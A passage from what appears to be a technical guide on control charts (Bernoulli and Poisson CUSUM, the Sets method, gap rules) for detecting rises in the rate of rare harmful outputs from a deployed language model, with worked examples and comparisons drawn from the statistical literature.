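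The one exception is a threshold about one event high. An event raises the total from zero to 1 − 1/m. If the threshold is no higher than that, every event triggers a signal, and the chart averages one baseline event between false alarms. If the threshold is 1, the chart needs a second event to signal. A chart tuned to detect a doubling of the event rate then averages three baseline events between false alarms, and no threshold gives it an average between one and three.

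For the running example, this is a choice between a false alarm every day and one every three days, and the operator wants neither. At a baseline of 1 in 10 million and the same traffic, the choice is between a false alarm every 100 days and one every 300 days. An operator who wanted one every 250 days would have to change m instead. With a larger m, the second event can come later and still trigger a signal. In the extreme case, the chart signals at every second event, or every 200 days.

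Intervals between 100 and 200 days require randomization, in which some borderline outcomes trigger a signal only with a set probability. RDocumentation's *Compute steady-state ARLs of Poisson EWMA control charts* lists a function that finds thresholds and randomization constants for the Poisson CUSUM, which adds up counts per period. Randomization makes comparisons between charts exact, but an operator might struggle to explain to colleagues why one harmful output raised an alarm and an identical one did not.

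### Detection times for the running example

The next table shows how quickly the running example's chart detects rises of different sizes. The chart is tuned to a doubling in every row, with a threshold of 6.55 and a false alarm every 365 days. The first three columns of results are for a chart that starts at zero when the rise begins, and the last is for a chart that has already been running for a long time.

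| Actual rise | Events to signal | Interactions | Days | Days, steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41 | 2.73 million | 27.3 | 25.8 |
| 2 times | 20 | 980,000 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 5 times | 9.4 | 187,000 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 8.0 | 80,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A 50% increase in the event rate takes nearly three times as long to detect as a doubling, and twice as many harmful outputs occur before detection. At 1.5 events a day, the rate is only just above the chart's reference value of 1.44, so the total barely trends upward and crosses the threshold mainly because of chance clusters of events.

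For large rises, the number of events before a signal hardly falls as the rise gets larger. A chart starting at zero needs at least seven events to pass a threshold of 6.55, however close together they come. After a tenfold rise, it signals at the seventh event in 10% of runs, at the eighth in 78% and at the ninth in 12%. Run lengths are usually less regular than this. *Exact run length distributions for one-sided exponential CUSUM schemes* (Gan, 1992) derived formulas for the whole distribution of run lengths and found it highly skewed, so some waits after small rises are much longer than the average.

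Retuning the chart shortens these delays only modestly. Bourke's tables give the best steady-state delays for charts that average 300 and 500 events between false alarms, and the running example lies between the two. A chart designed for a tenfold rise detects one in 4.7 to 5.0 events, compared with 7.0 for the running example's chart in steady state, which saves about five hours. A chart designed for a 1.5-fold rise detects one in 21 to 25 days, compared with 25.8. The operator gains little from correctly guessing the size of a large rise, because the delay is already less than a day.

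### Rarer events at the same traffic

Suppose the operator still grades 100,000 interactions a day, but the harmful output is ten or a hundred times rarer. There are two ways to carry the design over.

If the threshold stays at 6.55, run lengths measured in events don't change as the baseline rate falls, but they grow in calendar time. When the baseline drops from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, the time between false alarms rises from 10 years to 100, and the time to detect a doubling rises from 98 days to 980. The model will probably be out of service by then.

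The alternative is to keep the false alarm rate at one a year and lower the threshold. The table shows the average time to detect each rise, with the average number of events in brackets. All the charts are tuned to detect a doubling and start at zero.

| | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events expected in a year at baseline | 365 | 36.5 | 3.65 |
| Threshold | 6.55 | 3.56 | 1.34 |
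| Rise of 1.5 times | 27 days (41) | 94 days (14) | 197 days (3.0) |
| Rise of 2 times | 9.8 days (20) | 46 days (9.2) | 132 days (2.6) |
| Rise of 5 times | 1.9 days (9.4) | 10 days (5.2) | 42 days (2.1) |
| Rise of 10 times | 0.8 days (8.0) | 4.4 days (4.4) | 20 days (2.0) |

Detecting a doubled rate takes only 13 times as long for an event that is a hundred times rarer, because the chart signals on much less evidence. At 1 in 10 million, any two events within 46 days of each other trigger a signal. The chart signals every 132 days on average after the rate doubles and every 365 days if it hasn't, so a single signal is rather weak evidence that the rate has changed.

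At the rarest baseline, the wait for events also sets a lower limit on detection time that better statistics can't reduce. A chart that signaled at every event would give a false alarm every 100 days, which is too often, so the operator must normally wait for a second event. After a tenfold rise in the rate, two events take 20 days on average, and the chart in the table takes hardly longer than that. After a doubling, two events take 100 days.

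At higher baselines, a chart could in principle signal after only two events, but it would perform badly. In the running example, a rule that signals when two events occur within four minutes gives about one false alarm a year. After a tenfold rise, events are still 2.4 hours apart on average, so two rarely occur within four minutes. The rule takes 38 events, or 3.8 days, to signal, while the CUSUM takes 0.8 days. For a tenfold rise, the thresholds in Bourke's tables correspond to about 3.1 to 3.3 events, so a chart starting at zero needs at least four events to signal.

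Grading more traffic, if more is available, shortens all these times in proportion. Varying the amount graded can also help. *The SPRT chart for monitoring a proportion* examined a chart that runs a short sequential test at each sampling point, inspecting items until the evidence clearly supports one conclusion. It therefore inspects more items after a small rise, when the evidence is unclear. With the same false-alarm rate and the same average amount of inspection at the baseline rate, the chart detected changes much faster than a CUSUM. An operator who grades only a sample could do something similar by grading more interactions whenever the total is high, provided they can afford the extra grading at short notice.

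## Deciding whether to count by interaction or by period

Grading results often arrive as daily or weekly totals. An operator can run a CUSUM on these totals instead of on single interactions. The chart then needs only one number per period, but it normally signals only at the end of a period and does not account for how events were spread within that period.

### The Poisson CUSUM

Lucas described the standard chart for such totals in *Counted Data CUSUM's* in 1985. Let λ0 be the expected count per period at the baseline rate and λ1 the expected count at the target rate. Under the Poisson formula, a count of X is

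(λ1/λ0)^X e^(−(λ1 − λ0))

times as probable at the target rate as at the baseline rate. The logarithm of this ratio is the period's score:

X ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)

Dividing by ln(λ1/λ0) makes each event worth 1 again, and the chart becomes

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + X − k), with k = (λ1 − λ0) / ln(λ1/λ0)

The reference value k is therefore the difference between the two expected counts divided by the logarithm of their ratio. In the running example, k is 1.44 events (1/ln 2) for daily counts and 10.1 events for weekly counts.

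The binomial CUSUM is the same chart with exact binomial probabilities for a sample of n interactions. Its reference value is n times that of the Bernoulli CUSUM. For a day in the running example, the binomial and Poisson values agree to five decimal places.

The Bernoulli CUSUM also subtracts 1.44 over a full day, but it can reset to zero after any interaction. Suppose both charts are at zero in the morning, and the day's three events all come in the last hour. The Bernoulli total stays at zero through the quiet hours and ends the day at about 2.9. The daily chart subtracts the full 1.44 from the count of three and ends at 1.56.

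### How finely the false-alarm rate can be set

A plain daily limit gives the operator very little choice of false-alarm rate. The Poisson CUSUM adds up counts from several days, so it has more possible totals and usable thresholds. If the operator rounds k to 1.5, every total is a multiple of one half. The table gives exact run lengths for a chart that starts at zero, with any doubling beginning at the start of a day.

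| Daily chart | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain limit | 5 events | 273 days | 19 days |
| Plain limit | 6 events | 1,683 days | 60 days |
| Poisson CUSUM, k = 1.5 | 4 | 122 days | 7.5 days |
| Poisson CUSUM, k = 1.5 | 4.5 | 184 days | 8.5 days |
| Poisson CUSUM, k = 1.5 | 5 | 274 days | 9.4 days |
| Poisson CUSUM, k = 1.5 | 5.5 | 408 days | 10.4 days |

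Raising the CUSUM's threshold by one step lengthens the interval between false alarms by about half, while raising the plain limit by one event multiplies it by six. With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM has almost the same false-alarm interval as the five-event limit but detects a doubling of the event rate in half the time.

The target of 365 days still falls between two settings. A less rounded k, such as 1.44, allows more totals and smaller steps, but the steps are uneven because some totals occur far more often than others. In *Likelihood-Based EWMA Charts for Monitoring Poisson Count Data With Time-Varying Sample Sizes*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2012) had this problem with a chart tuned to detect a doubling of the rate, with ten events expected per period. They wanted an average of 300 periods between false alarms but could get only about 230 or 377. Their threshold was almost exactly the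 total that a chart at zero reaches after a period with 20 events, and whether such a period triggers a signal seems to account for the whole gap.

Knoth's free R function *pois.cusum.arl* computes the average run length of a Poisson CUSUM chart with Lucas's Markov chain method. A companion function, *pois.cusum.crit*, finds the lowest threshold that meets a false-alarm target, with or without randomization.

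Coarse settings are mainly a problem when counts are small. At the GPT-5.4 rate for fabricated facts, 322 a day in 100,000 responses, even a plain daily limit can be set quite precisely. When the false-alarm interval is near one year, raising that limit by one event lengthens the interval by only about a fifth.

### What counting by period costs

The next table compares counting periods in the running example. Each chart uses the available setting that comes closest to one false alarm a year. For the weekly chart, that is a reference value of 10 and a threshold of 4, since a threshold of 3 would give a false alarm every 231 days. In the table, the interaction-by-interaction chart is assumed to be at zero when the rise begins. For the charts that count by period, the rise is assumed to begin at a random moment in a period that the chart entered at zero.

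| Counting period | Average time between false alarms | Time to detect a 1.5-fold rise | Time to detect a doubling | Time to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single interaction | 365 days | 27 days | 9.8 days | 0.8 days |
| Day | 408 days | 30 days | 10.3 days | 1.2 days |
| Week | 433 days | 30 days | 12.3 days | 4.3 days |
| 30 days | 337 days | 33 days | 23 days | 16 days |

Some of these differences come from the unequal false-alarm rates. An interaction-by-interaction chart that gave a false alarm every 408 days would take 10.1 days to detect a doubling, so daily counting delays detection by about five hours. By the same comparison, weekly counting delays it by two days and 30-day counting by nearly two weeks.

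The delay added by counting by period depends mostly on how long the period is compared with the time detection would take anyway. A 1.5-fold rise takes about four weeks to detect even with the best chart, so waiting for the end of a week adds little. A tenfold rise produces strong evidence within a day, so nearly all of the weekly chart's delay comes from waiting for the week to end. On average, half a period remains when the rise begins. If very little remains, the count may not reach the threshold until the end of the next period.

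The 30-day row is really a plain limit of 38 events rather than a CUSUM. The reference value for 30 days is 43 events, so a CUSUM would not rise in any month with fewer than 43, but one false alarm a year requires a signal at about 38. With a period this long and false alarms this frequent, the operator has to judge each month's count separately instead of accumulating across months.

In *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000), Reynolds and Stoumbos compared the binomial and Bernoulli CUSUMs under more realistic conditions than in their 1999 paper. In their model, an inspector examines n items in a row, then pauses, and the rate can change at any time, including partway through a sample. The two charts performed similarly for small and moderate rises in the rate, but the Bernoulli chart detected large rises sooner. Reynolds and Stoumbos also recommended fairly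 small samples. They were surprised that both CUSUMs outperformed the percentage chart even for large rises, which that chart is supposed to detect well.

The pauses help explain why the two charts gave such similar results. If an inspector works for an hour and then stops until the next day, plotting each item as it comes can save at most an hour. An operator who grades continuously could gain more from the Bernoulli chart.

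In 2013 Schuh, Woodall and Camelio studied the same trade-off for events in continuous time. According to Bourke, they compared Poisson and exponential CUSUMs by their average time to signal.

*Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019), a review of charts based on the gaps between events, concludes that counting by period always delays detection because the counts take time to accumulate. An operator who sees events as they happen can avoid part of that delay. A count can only grow during a period, so the operator can act as soon as it is high enough to guarantee a signal at the end. The weekly chart signals at 14 events if it starts the week at zero. After a tenfold rise in the event rate, 14 events take at most a day and a half on average, and acting early cuts the detection time from 4.3 days to a little over one. The number of false alarms stays the same, although each comes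 slightly sooner.

### When traffic varies

The Poisson CUSUM adjusts easily to changing traffic. If the operator grades n interactions in a period, the two expected counts are np0 and np1, and the reference value for that period is

k = n(p1 − p0) / ln(p1/p0)

In the running example, k is 0.72 on a day with 50,000 graded interactions and 2.89 on a day with 200,000. Three events add 2.28 to the total on the quiet day and only 0.11 on the busy one.

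Ryan and Woodall (2010), in *Control Charts for Poisson Count Data with Varying Sample Sizes*, simulated several CUSUM and EWMA charts with randomly varying traffic. The likelihood-based CUSUM was best at detecting the size of rise it was designed for. But *Weighted CUSUM Control Charts for Monitoring Poisson Processes* warns that a conventional Poisson CUSUM can perform poorly when the actual rise is a different size, especially if traffic also varies.

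Adjusting k does not keep the false-alarm rate constant. Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds of two charts for a steady ten expected events per period, then ran both with other traffic patterns. One was the CUSUM described above. The other was their own EWMA chart, which divides a weighted average of recent counts by an average of recent traffic with the same weights, then tests whether the ratio is above the baseline.

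| Expected events per period | Periods between false alarms, CUSUM | Periods between false alarms, EWMA chart |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 10 | 377 | 300 |
| Random, between 10 and 15 | 375 | 300 |
| Growing from about 5 to 14 | 372 | 293 |
| Growing from about 5 to 28 | 999 | 283 |
| Falling from about 4.5 to 1 | 355 | 307 |
| Rising and falling between 1 and 11 | 308 | 304 |

The CUSUM's false alarms became much rarer when traffic grew quickly. At the baseline rate, the total's average fall per period grows in proportion to traffic, while random variation grows only with the square root of traffic, so chance clusters are less likely to raise the total from one period to the next. The threshold is then higher than it needs to be, and the chart detects real rises later than it could.

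At the running example's low counts, the discreteness of the chart's totals can affect the time between false alarms more than traffic growth does. Suppose traffic doubles to 200,000 interactions a day, and the operator raises the daily chart's reference value from 1.5 to 3. The time between false alarms falls from 274 days to 188 with a threshold of 5, but barely changes with a threshold of 5.5, going from 408 days to 412. With a reference value of 3, the totals are whole numbers, so a threshold of 5.5 works as though it were 6.

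*Early Detection of a Change in Poisson Rate* (Mei, Han and Tsui, 2011) proposed two other adjustments. One divides each period's score by its traffic, and the other sets the threshold in proportion to traffic. In the paper's simulations, these adjustments sometimes detected a rise in the event rate more efficiently than the likelihood-based charts.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this advantage is largely an illusion. They set the thresholds for the fast-growth pattern so that each chart would average about 300 periods between false alarms. Both adjusted charts then gave a false alarm within the first 30 periods in about 72% of runs, compared with 26% for the ordinary CUSUM and 10% for their own chart. Half of the adjusted charts' runs ended within 12 periods, and a few extremely long runs raised the average. A chart that signals so often at the start will also seem quick to detect a rise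 that comes early. The argument is convincing, and this is another case in which the average run length hides what the operator most needs to know, here the high chance of an early false alarm.

All of these thresholds depend on a forecast of traffic, which an operator may not have for a new product. Shen, Zou and colleagues (2013), in *Monitoring Poisson Count Data with Probability Control Limits*, avoid the forecast by calculating a new threshold each period, once its traffic is known. They demonstrated the method on an EWMA chart, but it also works for a CUSUM:

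1. Simulate 50,000 charts at the baseline rate, giving each a random count based on the traffic actually observed in the period.
2. Set the threshold so that a chosen share of the simulated charts exceed it. For one false alarm a year on a daily chart, the share is 1 in 365, or about 137 charts.
3. Compare the real chart with this threshold.
4. If it does not signal, discard the simulated charts that exceeded the threshold, and draw the next period's 50,000 starting values from the rest.

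The chance of a false alarm, given that none has occurred yet, is then the same in every period, regardless of traffic. With about one event a day, many simulated charts have the same total, so the operator can only approximate the chosen share.

A simpler option for an operator with plenty of traffic is to grade a random sample of the same size every day. This keeps the reference value and threshold fixed, as does plotting a point after every 100,000 graded interactions, however long they take. With the second method, the false-alarm interval is constant in interactions but not in days.

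### Practical reasons to count by period

Zwetsloot and Woodall (2021), in *A Review of Some Sampling and Aggregation Strategies*, say that grouping data into fixed time intervals is very common. In later advice to practitioners, Zwetsloot and colleagues write that grouping can remove noise and reduce the correlation between successive values. It also loses information, so they advise against overdoing it. For a language model, the case for grouping depends on how the results arrive and how common the event is.

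If a grader processes the whole day's interactions after midnight, counting by interaction loses its speed advantage, because no chart can signal before then. The operator can still run a Bernoulli CUSUM through the batch in its original order, but signals will come half a day later on average. That raises the average time to detect a doubling of the event rate from 9.8 days to about 10.3, the same as for the daily counts, so the operator may as well use whichever chart is easier to maintain.

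Privacy rules can make it necessary to count over a much longer period. Suppose a company hides any count below five from its analysts so that they cannot trace an event to one person. In the running example, at the baseline rate, this would hide 99.6% of daily counts and 17% of weekly counts. Two-week totals would be visible about 99.8% of the time, but a chart of them would be slow to detect a large rise. Running the chart inside the restricted system and releasing only its signals would protect the same people without that delay.

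Daily cycles are a good reason to count by the day when events are common. Suppose traffic is steady around the clock but all the events occur between midnight and noon, perhaps because of who uses the model at those hours. The daily count still follows a Poisson distribution with the same mean, but the event rate per interaction is twice its average every morning. At 322 events a day, the total on an interaction-by-interaction chart would climb by about 90 each morning, enough to cause a false alarm every day. At one event a day, the average climb is less than 0.3, which is small compared with a threshold of 6.55. A weekly cycle has a similar effect on daily counts, and the operator can handle it by giving each day of the week its own baseline.

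Grouping does not remove bursts of events from a single user, so the operator still has to deal with those before counting.

For an event as rare as the one in the running example, daily counts are a reasonable choice even when finer data are available, unless a delay of a few hours in detecting a large rise would cause serious harm. Weekly counts are harder to justify without a constraint such as a privacy rule. After a tenfold rise, about 43 harmful outputs occur before a signal from a weekly chart that signals only at the end of the week, compared with 12 for the daily chart and 8 for the interaction-by-interaction chart.

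## Deciding between the Sets method and the Bernoulli CUSUM

The Sets method, which Chen devised for birth-defect registries, signals when n consecutive gaps between events, counted in births or in graded interactions, are all shorter than a fixed limit. It needs no running total and only one comparison per event, so people can apply it with pencil and paper. It generally detects a rise more slowly than a CUSUM, by an amount that depends on n, but it can detect a large rise faster than a CUSUM tuned to a small one.

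### How long the Sets method takes

Let q be the probability that a single gap is short, and let A(j) be the average number of events needed to get j short gaps in a row. Once there are j − 1 of them, the next event either completes the run, with probability q, or sends the count back to zero. So

A(j) = A(j − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) A(j)

which rearranges to A(j) = (A(j − 1) + 1) / q. Starting from A(0) = 0, the average for n short gaps is

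1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qⁿ = (1 − qⁿ) / ((1 − q) qⁿ)

Suppose the operator in the running example requires five short gaps in a row. If a third of gaps are short at the baseline rate, the average time to a false alarm is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 events, or about 363 days, which is very close to the target of 365. The limit for a short gap is then about 40,500 interactions, or 9.7 hours, because a third of baseline gaps are shorter than that. If the event rate doubles, 56% of gaps fall under this limit, and the Sets method signals after an average of 40 events, or 20 days. The CUSUM signals after an average of 20 events, or 9.8 days.

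However, five gaps is not the best choice for detecting a doubling of the rate. The next table compares several versions of the rule, each set to give a false alarm every 365 days. The fresh-start figures assume that the rate rises when monitoring begins, and the steady-state figures assume that it rises at a random moment.

| Rule | Limit on each gap | Doubling, fresh start | Doubling, steady state | Tenfold rise, steady state |
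|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 short gap | 4 minutes | 91.4 days | 91.9 days | 91 hours |
| 3 in a row | 3.8 hours | 33.1 days | 33.5 days | 14 hours |
| 5 in a row | 9.7 hours | 20.2 days | 20.5 days | 14 hours |
| 12 in a row | 27 hours | 13.7 days | 13.3 days | 27 hours |
| CUSUM tuned to a doubling | none | 9.8 days | 9.0 days | 17 hours |

From a fresh start, the Sets method detects a doubling of the event rate fastest with twelve gaps, but it still takes 40% longer than the Bernoulli CUSUM. A twelve-gap rule is also slow to detect a large rise, because it can't signal until twelve gaps have ended.

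### Where the evidence gets lost

The Sets method records only whether each gap was short, and one long gap resets the count to zero. In the five-gap version, which has a limit of 9.7 hours, four gaps of one hour followed by one of ten hours do not trigger a signal, even though this sequence is about 18 times as probable at the doubled rate as at the baseline rate. Five gaps of 9.6 hours do trigger a signal, although they are only about four times as probable at the doubled rate.

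If the CUSUM was at zero before the cluster began, the four one-hour gaps would raise it to 4.8, and the event after the ten-hour gap would raise it to 5.2. Two more events soon afterwards would take it past the threshold of 6.55, whereas the Sets method would need five new short gaps to signal.

With twelve gaps, the rule can even signal when the evidence suggests that nothing is wrong. Twelve successive gaps of 26.4 hours would trigger a signal, although they amount to 0.91 events a day, which is below the baseline rate. Such a sequence is about 130 times as probable at the baseline rate as at the doubled rate. The CUSUM total would return to zero during every gap. A sequence this regular would almost never occur.

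Counting short gaps loses no information for one kind of change, which Albers derives in *Control charts for health care monitoring under intermittent Out-of-Control behavior*. All gaps below the limit become more common by one constant factor, and all gaps above it become rarer by another, so the exact length of a gap within each group carries no information. Albers calls this answer "a bit exotic". A plain rise in the event rate does not fit it, because the frequency of the shortest gaps increases the most.

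### Modifications and an old disagreement

Barbujani and Calzolari compared the Sets method with a CUSUM in a Monte Carlo simulation in 1984. Chen responded with a letter to the journal the next year and published revised settings for the method in 1986. Gallus and colleagues presented a procedure for using the method that they called "optimal" in *On surveillance methods for congenital malformations* (1986). This procedure clearly improved on Chen's original one and was more efficient than the CUSUM in some conditions.

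In the table above, going from three gaps to twelve cuts the time to detect a doubling by more than half at the same false-alarm rate, so the improvement is easy to believe. The Sets method's better results than the CUSUM need more explanation. According to Woodall, comparisons in this period mostly used the Poisson CUSUM, with births grouped into arbitrary time periods. The Sets method used individual births, so part of its advantage may have come from finer data.

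In the running example, a CUSUM on 30-day counts takes 23 days to detect a doubling, longer than either the five-gap or the twelve-gap rule. A CUSUM on weekly counts takes 4.3 days to detect a tenfold rise, while the five-gap rule takes 14 hours. Neither result holds for a CUSUM that updates after every interaction and is tuned to the rise in question. In a 1987 review, Barbujani listed the delay from grouping and the assumption of a constant birth rate as disadvantages of the CUSUM in general, but Woodall points out that both apply only to the Poisson version.

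To repair the Sets method, Wolter (1987) and Radaelli (1992) proposed scoring each gap 1 if it is short and −1 otherwise, and running a cumulative sum on the scores. A long gap then subtracts one point instead of erasing the whole record. In the running example, a version of this chart with a limit of 12 hours, a reset at zero and a signal at a total of 8 detects a doubling in 12.4 days from a fresh start. That is somewhat faster than the best Sets design, which takes 13.7 days, but the chart still discards the lengths of the gaps and is slower than the CUSUM.

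Sitter and colleagues (1990) instead required more evidence, raising an alarm only when two Sets signals occur within a specified number of events of each other. The method performed well in their analysis, but the calculated run lengths included a hidden head start. Such a rule needs a convention for the first Sets signal, which has no predecessor. If the start of monitoring counts as a signal, for instance, one early Sets signal is enough for an alarm, while later alarms require two. Woodall reports that the advantage disappeared in a steady-state analysis, where the modified method detected a delayed rise no better than the original.

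The original Sets method has a slight head start because its first gap runs from the beginning of monitoring, as though an event had just occurred. For the five-gap rule in the running example, this makes the fresh-start figure slightly better than the steady-state figure (20.2 days against 20.5). For the CUSUM, the steady-state figure is better (9.0 days against 9.8). Comparing both methods from a fresh start, as nearly all the published comparisons did, therefore favors the Sets method.

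### The comparison by Sego, Woodall and Reynolds

In *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008) made the most thorough attempt to decide between the methods. They compared the Bernoulli CUSUM with the Sets method and two of its modifications. They applied all the methods to the same ungrouped data, a sequence of single births, each with or without the malformation.

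They chose the charts' settings by a minimax criterion, which in general means choosing the option with the least bad worst result. They needed a common principle because each method has at least two settings, and many pairs of settings give the same false-alarm rate. The comparison between methods depends on which settings are used. The CUSUM detects a doubling nearly four times as fast as the three-gap rule in the table above, but only about one and a half times as fast as the twelve-gap rule.

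They then compared the charts by steady-state average run length, so that no method had an advantage because of how it starts. Across an extensive set of cases, the Bernoulli CUSUM did better than the Sets method and both modifications "except in a very few instances".

Sego's dissertation, *Applications of Control Charts in Medicine and Epidemiology*, reached the same conclusion and criticized the earlier literature more bluntly. It argued that many published comparisons reached misleading conclusions because they made unrealistic assumptions or overlooked implicit ones.

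The few exceptions do not contradict the optimality theorem, which does not cover the steady state or rises that the CUSUM is not tuned to. In the table, for example, the three-gap and five-gap rules detect a tenfold rise about three hours sooner than a CUSUM tuned to a doubling. A CUSUM tuned to a tenfold rise would take between 11 and 12 hours, which is faster than either rule. An operator who expects large rises would therefore gain more by retuning the CUSUM than by replacing it.

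The result also agrees with what statisticians knew about similar rules used in factories. Woodall notes that the Sets method is a special case of the runs rules that Page described in 1955. These rules signal when points form a suspicious sequence, such as several in a row near a limit. Champ and Woodall showed in 1987 that, for normally distributed measurements, a wide range of such rules makes an ordinary control chart more sensitive to small and moderate changes, but that the CUSUM is even more sensitive.

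### Counting to the r-th event

Several other charts also use the gaps between events. A g chart plots the number of opportunities between events, and a t chart plots the elapsed time. A point below the lower limit on either chart means the event has become more common, and a point above the upper limit is usually good news, according to documentation from the software maker JMP.

Conventional three-sigma limits work poorly here. In the running example, gaps have a mean of one day and a standard deviation of almost exactly one day, so the lower limit would be minus two days and the chart could never signal a rise in the event rate. A probability-based lower limit avoids this, but allowing one false alarm a year gives the four-minute rule in the table, which is the slowest to detect a doubling of the rate. Single points on a g chart are therefore not a reliable way to catch a moderate rise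 at this event rate, although the chart is still a good way to display the record.

A t chart also requires that opportunities for the event arise at a roughly constant rate. SAS's *The RAREEVENTS Procedure* gives the example of accidental needle sticks in a hospital, where the time between accidents is a fair measure only if staff handle needles about equally often every day. Otherwise, one should count the opportunities instead. The same documentation advises against using either chart for clustered events, such as cases of a contagious disease.

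Waiting for several events before judging detects an increase in the event rate much faster than judging each gap on its own. The cumulative-count chart, also called the negative binomial chart, plots the number of interactions up to the r-th event, then starts a new block. It signals when a block is too short. With a false alarm every 200 events, Albers found that a chart with r = 1 takes 100 events to detect a doubling of the event rate, one with r = 3 takes 36.1 and one with r = 5 takes 21.9. The best value for detecting a doubling is r = 10, which takes 15.5 events. Albers suggests that values from 3 to 5 are often a sensible compromise, since they give most of the improvement and users may be reluctant to wait for longer blocks.

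These figures assume that the rise begins at the start of a block. If it begins partway through, the operator has to wait for the current block to finish, even if long gaps from before the rise have already made it too long to signal. The next table adds the delay for a rise at a random moment and at the worst moment, when a new block has already run too long without an event. The CUSUM has the same false-alarm rate as the Sets method and is tuned to detect a doubling of the event rate.

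| Chart | Events to detect a doubling, from the start of a block | From a random moment | From the worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| r = 3 | 36.1 | 38 | 39 |
| r = 5 | 21.9 | 24 | 27 |
| r = 10 | 15.5 | 18 | 26 |
| CUSUM | – | 15 | 17 |

The cumulative count's 15.5 events for r = 10 can't fairly be compared with the CUSUM's usual zero-state figure of 17, because 17 is the CUSUM's worst case and 15.5 is close to the cumulative count's best. Saccucci and colleagues complain about this kind of comparison. They write that journals have accepted new charts on the strength of fresh-start evaluations even though methods for steady-state ones were available, and that quality engineers have received misleading advice as a result. Bourke also warns of "sometimes-overstated claims" in a field where one review listed 165 articles on charts for the time between events.

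A reader of such an article can roughly check the worst-case delay without simulation. For a chart that judges events in blocks of r, it is r events plus the delay from the start of a block. For the Sets method, it is one event plus the fresh-start delay, because at worst one gap is already too long when the rise begins. With five gaps in the running example, the worst-case delay is 41 events, or about 21 days, so the fresh-start delay understates the worst case much less for the Sets method than for the block charts.

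### What still speaks for gap rules

The Sets method is usually recommended for its ease of use, and this argument has some merit. Anyone on a team can understand and check a rule such as "five harmful outputs in a row, each within ten hours of the last." But the Sets method is only slightly easier to calculate by hand, since the geometric CUSUM takes just one subtraction and one addition per event, so a small registry with no software could use either.

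A better argument for the Sets method is that it tolerates a wrong baseline. If the operator's estimate is 20% too low, the five-gap rule in the running example gives a false alarm every 166 days, compared with every 80 for the CUSUM. If the estimate is 10% too low, the intervals are 250 days for the five-gap rule and 166 for the CUSUM. But a chart that hardly reacts when the true rate is a little above the estimate will also be slow to react when the rate rises a little. A CUSUM designed around a higher baseline, as described earlier, has the same drawback.

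Gap rules can also work without a formula for how gaps are distributed, which is useful if risks vary between patients or prompts in a way that no simple model fits. Albers developed this idea for the MAX chart, a close relative of the Sets method that judges gaps in separate groups of r and signals when the longest gap in a group is short enough. The user sorts the gaps from the set-up period and takes one of them as the limit. With groups of five, 100 set-up gaps and a target of one false alarm every 1,000 events, the limit is the 35th shortest gap.

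If a simple model does fit, the MAX chart is only modestly slower than the cumulative count. At that false-alarm rate and with r = 5, it takes 80.9 events to detect a doubling, compared with 73.7. A CUSUM tuned to a doubling would take only about 25, so Albers shows only that the rule is good compared with other gap rules.

Albers (2011), in *Control charts for high-quality processes*, then examined a version that signals after r consecutive short gaps instead of using fixed groups. This is the Sets method with a limit taken from sorted data. The two versions differ little in the running example. With five gaps and a known gap distribution, both take about 40 events to detect a doubling in steady state. A limit taken from sorted data is less certain than one calculated from the estimated rate. With 100 set-up gaps, an error of one standard deviation in the sorted-data limit, in either direction,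 puts the five-gap rule's false-alarm interval at roughly 190 or 690 days. With the calculated limit, a 10% error in the rate puts it at 250 or 520 days. The sorted-data limit is therefore worth using only if the operator has real doubts about the model.

Gap rules look most attractive when a problem comes and goes, as might happen with a harmful prompt that circulates for a few hours at a time. Albers's paper on intermittent behavior considers a rise in which 43% of gaps keep their old average length and the rest are on average only an eighth as long, which halves the overall average. With a false alarm every 1,000 events, the MAX chart for five gaps takes 29.5 events to detect this rise. A more lenient rule, which requires only four of the five gaps to be short but sets a stricter limit on them, takes 20.8. For a steady doubling of the event rate, the MAX chart is faster, taking 80.9 events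 compared with 108 for the lenient rule. Albers did not include a CUSUM in this test, so the results do not establish that a gap rule is the best response to an intermittent problem.

For the running example, the Bernoulli CUSUM is the better choice unless the operator distrusts both the baseline estimate and the model behind it. Woodall, who worked with Sego on the comparison, finds the arguments for the CUSUM "far more convincing" than those for the Sets method. He adds that the CUSUM can be adjusted for each patient's risk, though Grigg and Farewell had already developed a risk-adjusted Sets method.

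An operator who chooses the CUSUM must still pick a target rate. Gap rules require a similar choice of n, because a large n suits small rises in the event rate and a small n suits large ones. *MIXMAX charts* (2012) addresses this by running a MAX chart with a large r alongside one with a small r.

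## Detecting a rise of unknown size

An operator seldom knows in advance how large a rise will be. A new way of getting around a model's safeguards might multiply the rate of harmful outputs by ten, while a small change to a system prompt might raise it by 30%. The table shows how CUSUMs with four target rates perform on three sizes of rise in the running example. Each chart starts at zero and averages 365 days between false alarms.

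| CUSUM tuned to | Time to detect a 1.3-fold rise | Time to detect a doubling | Time to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the baseline | 47 days | 11.8 days | 30 hours |
| 1.5 times | 48 days | 10.6 days | 25 hours |
| 2 times | 58 days | 9.8 days | 19 hours |
| 10 times | 128 days | 25 days | 12 hours |

Tuning a chart to too large a rise delays detection more than tuning it to too small a rise. The chart tuned to a doubling takes 11 days longer than the best chart to detect a 1.3-fold rise, but only 7 hours longer to detect a tenfold rise. To detect a doubling, the chart tuned to a tenfold rise takes 25 days, while the chart tuned to a 1.3-fold rise takes 12.

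The reason is that the chart tuned to a doubling has a reference value of 1.44 times the baseline. A 1.3-fold rise leaves the event rate below that value, so the chart's total still tends to fall, and it signals only after a chance cluster of events. The delay grows quickly as the threshold goes up. With thresholds set to give one false alarm every ten years, the chart tuned to a doubling would take 168 days to detect a 1.3-fold rise, compared with 97 days for a chart tuned to that rise.

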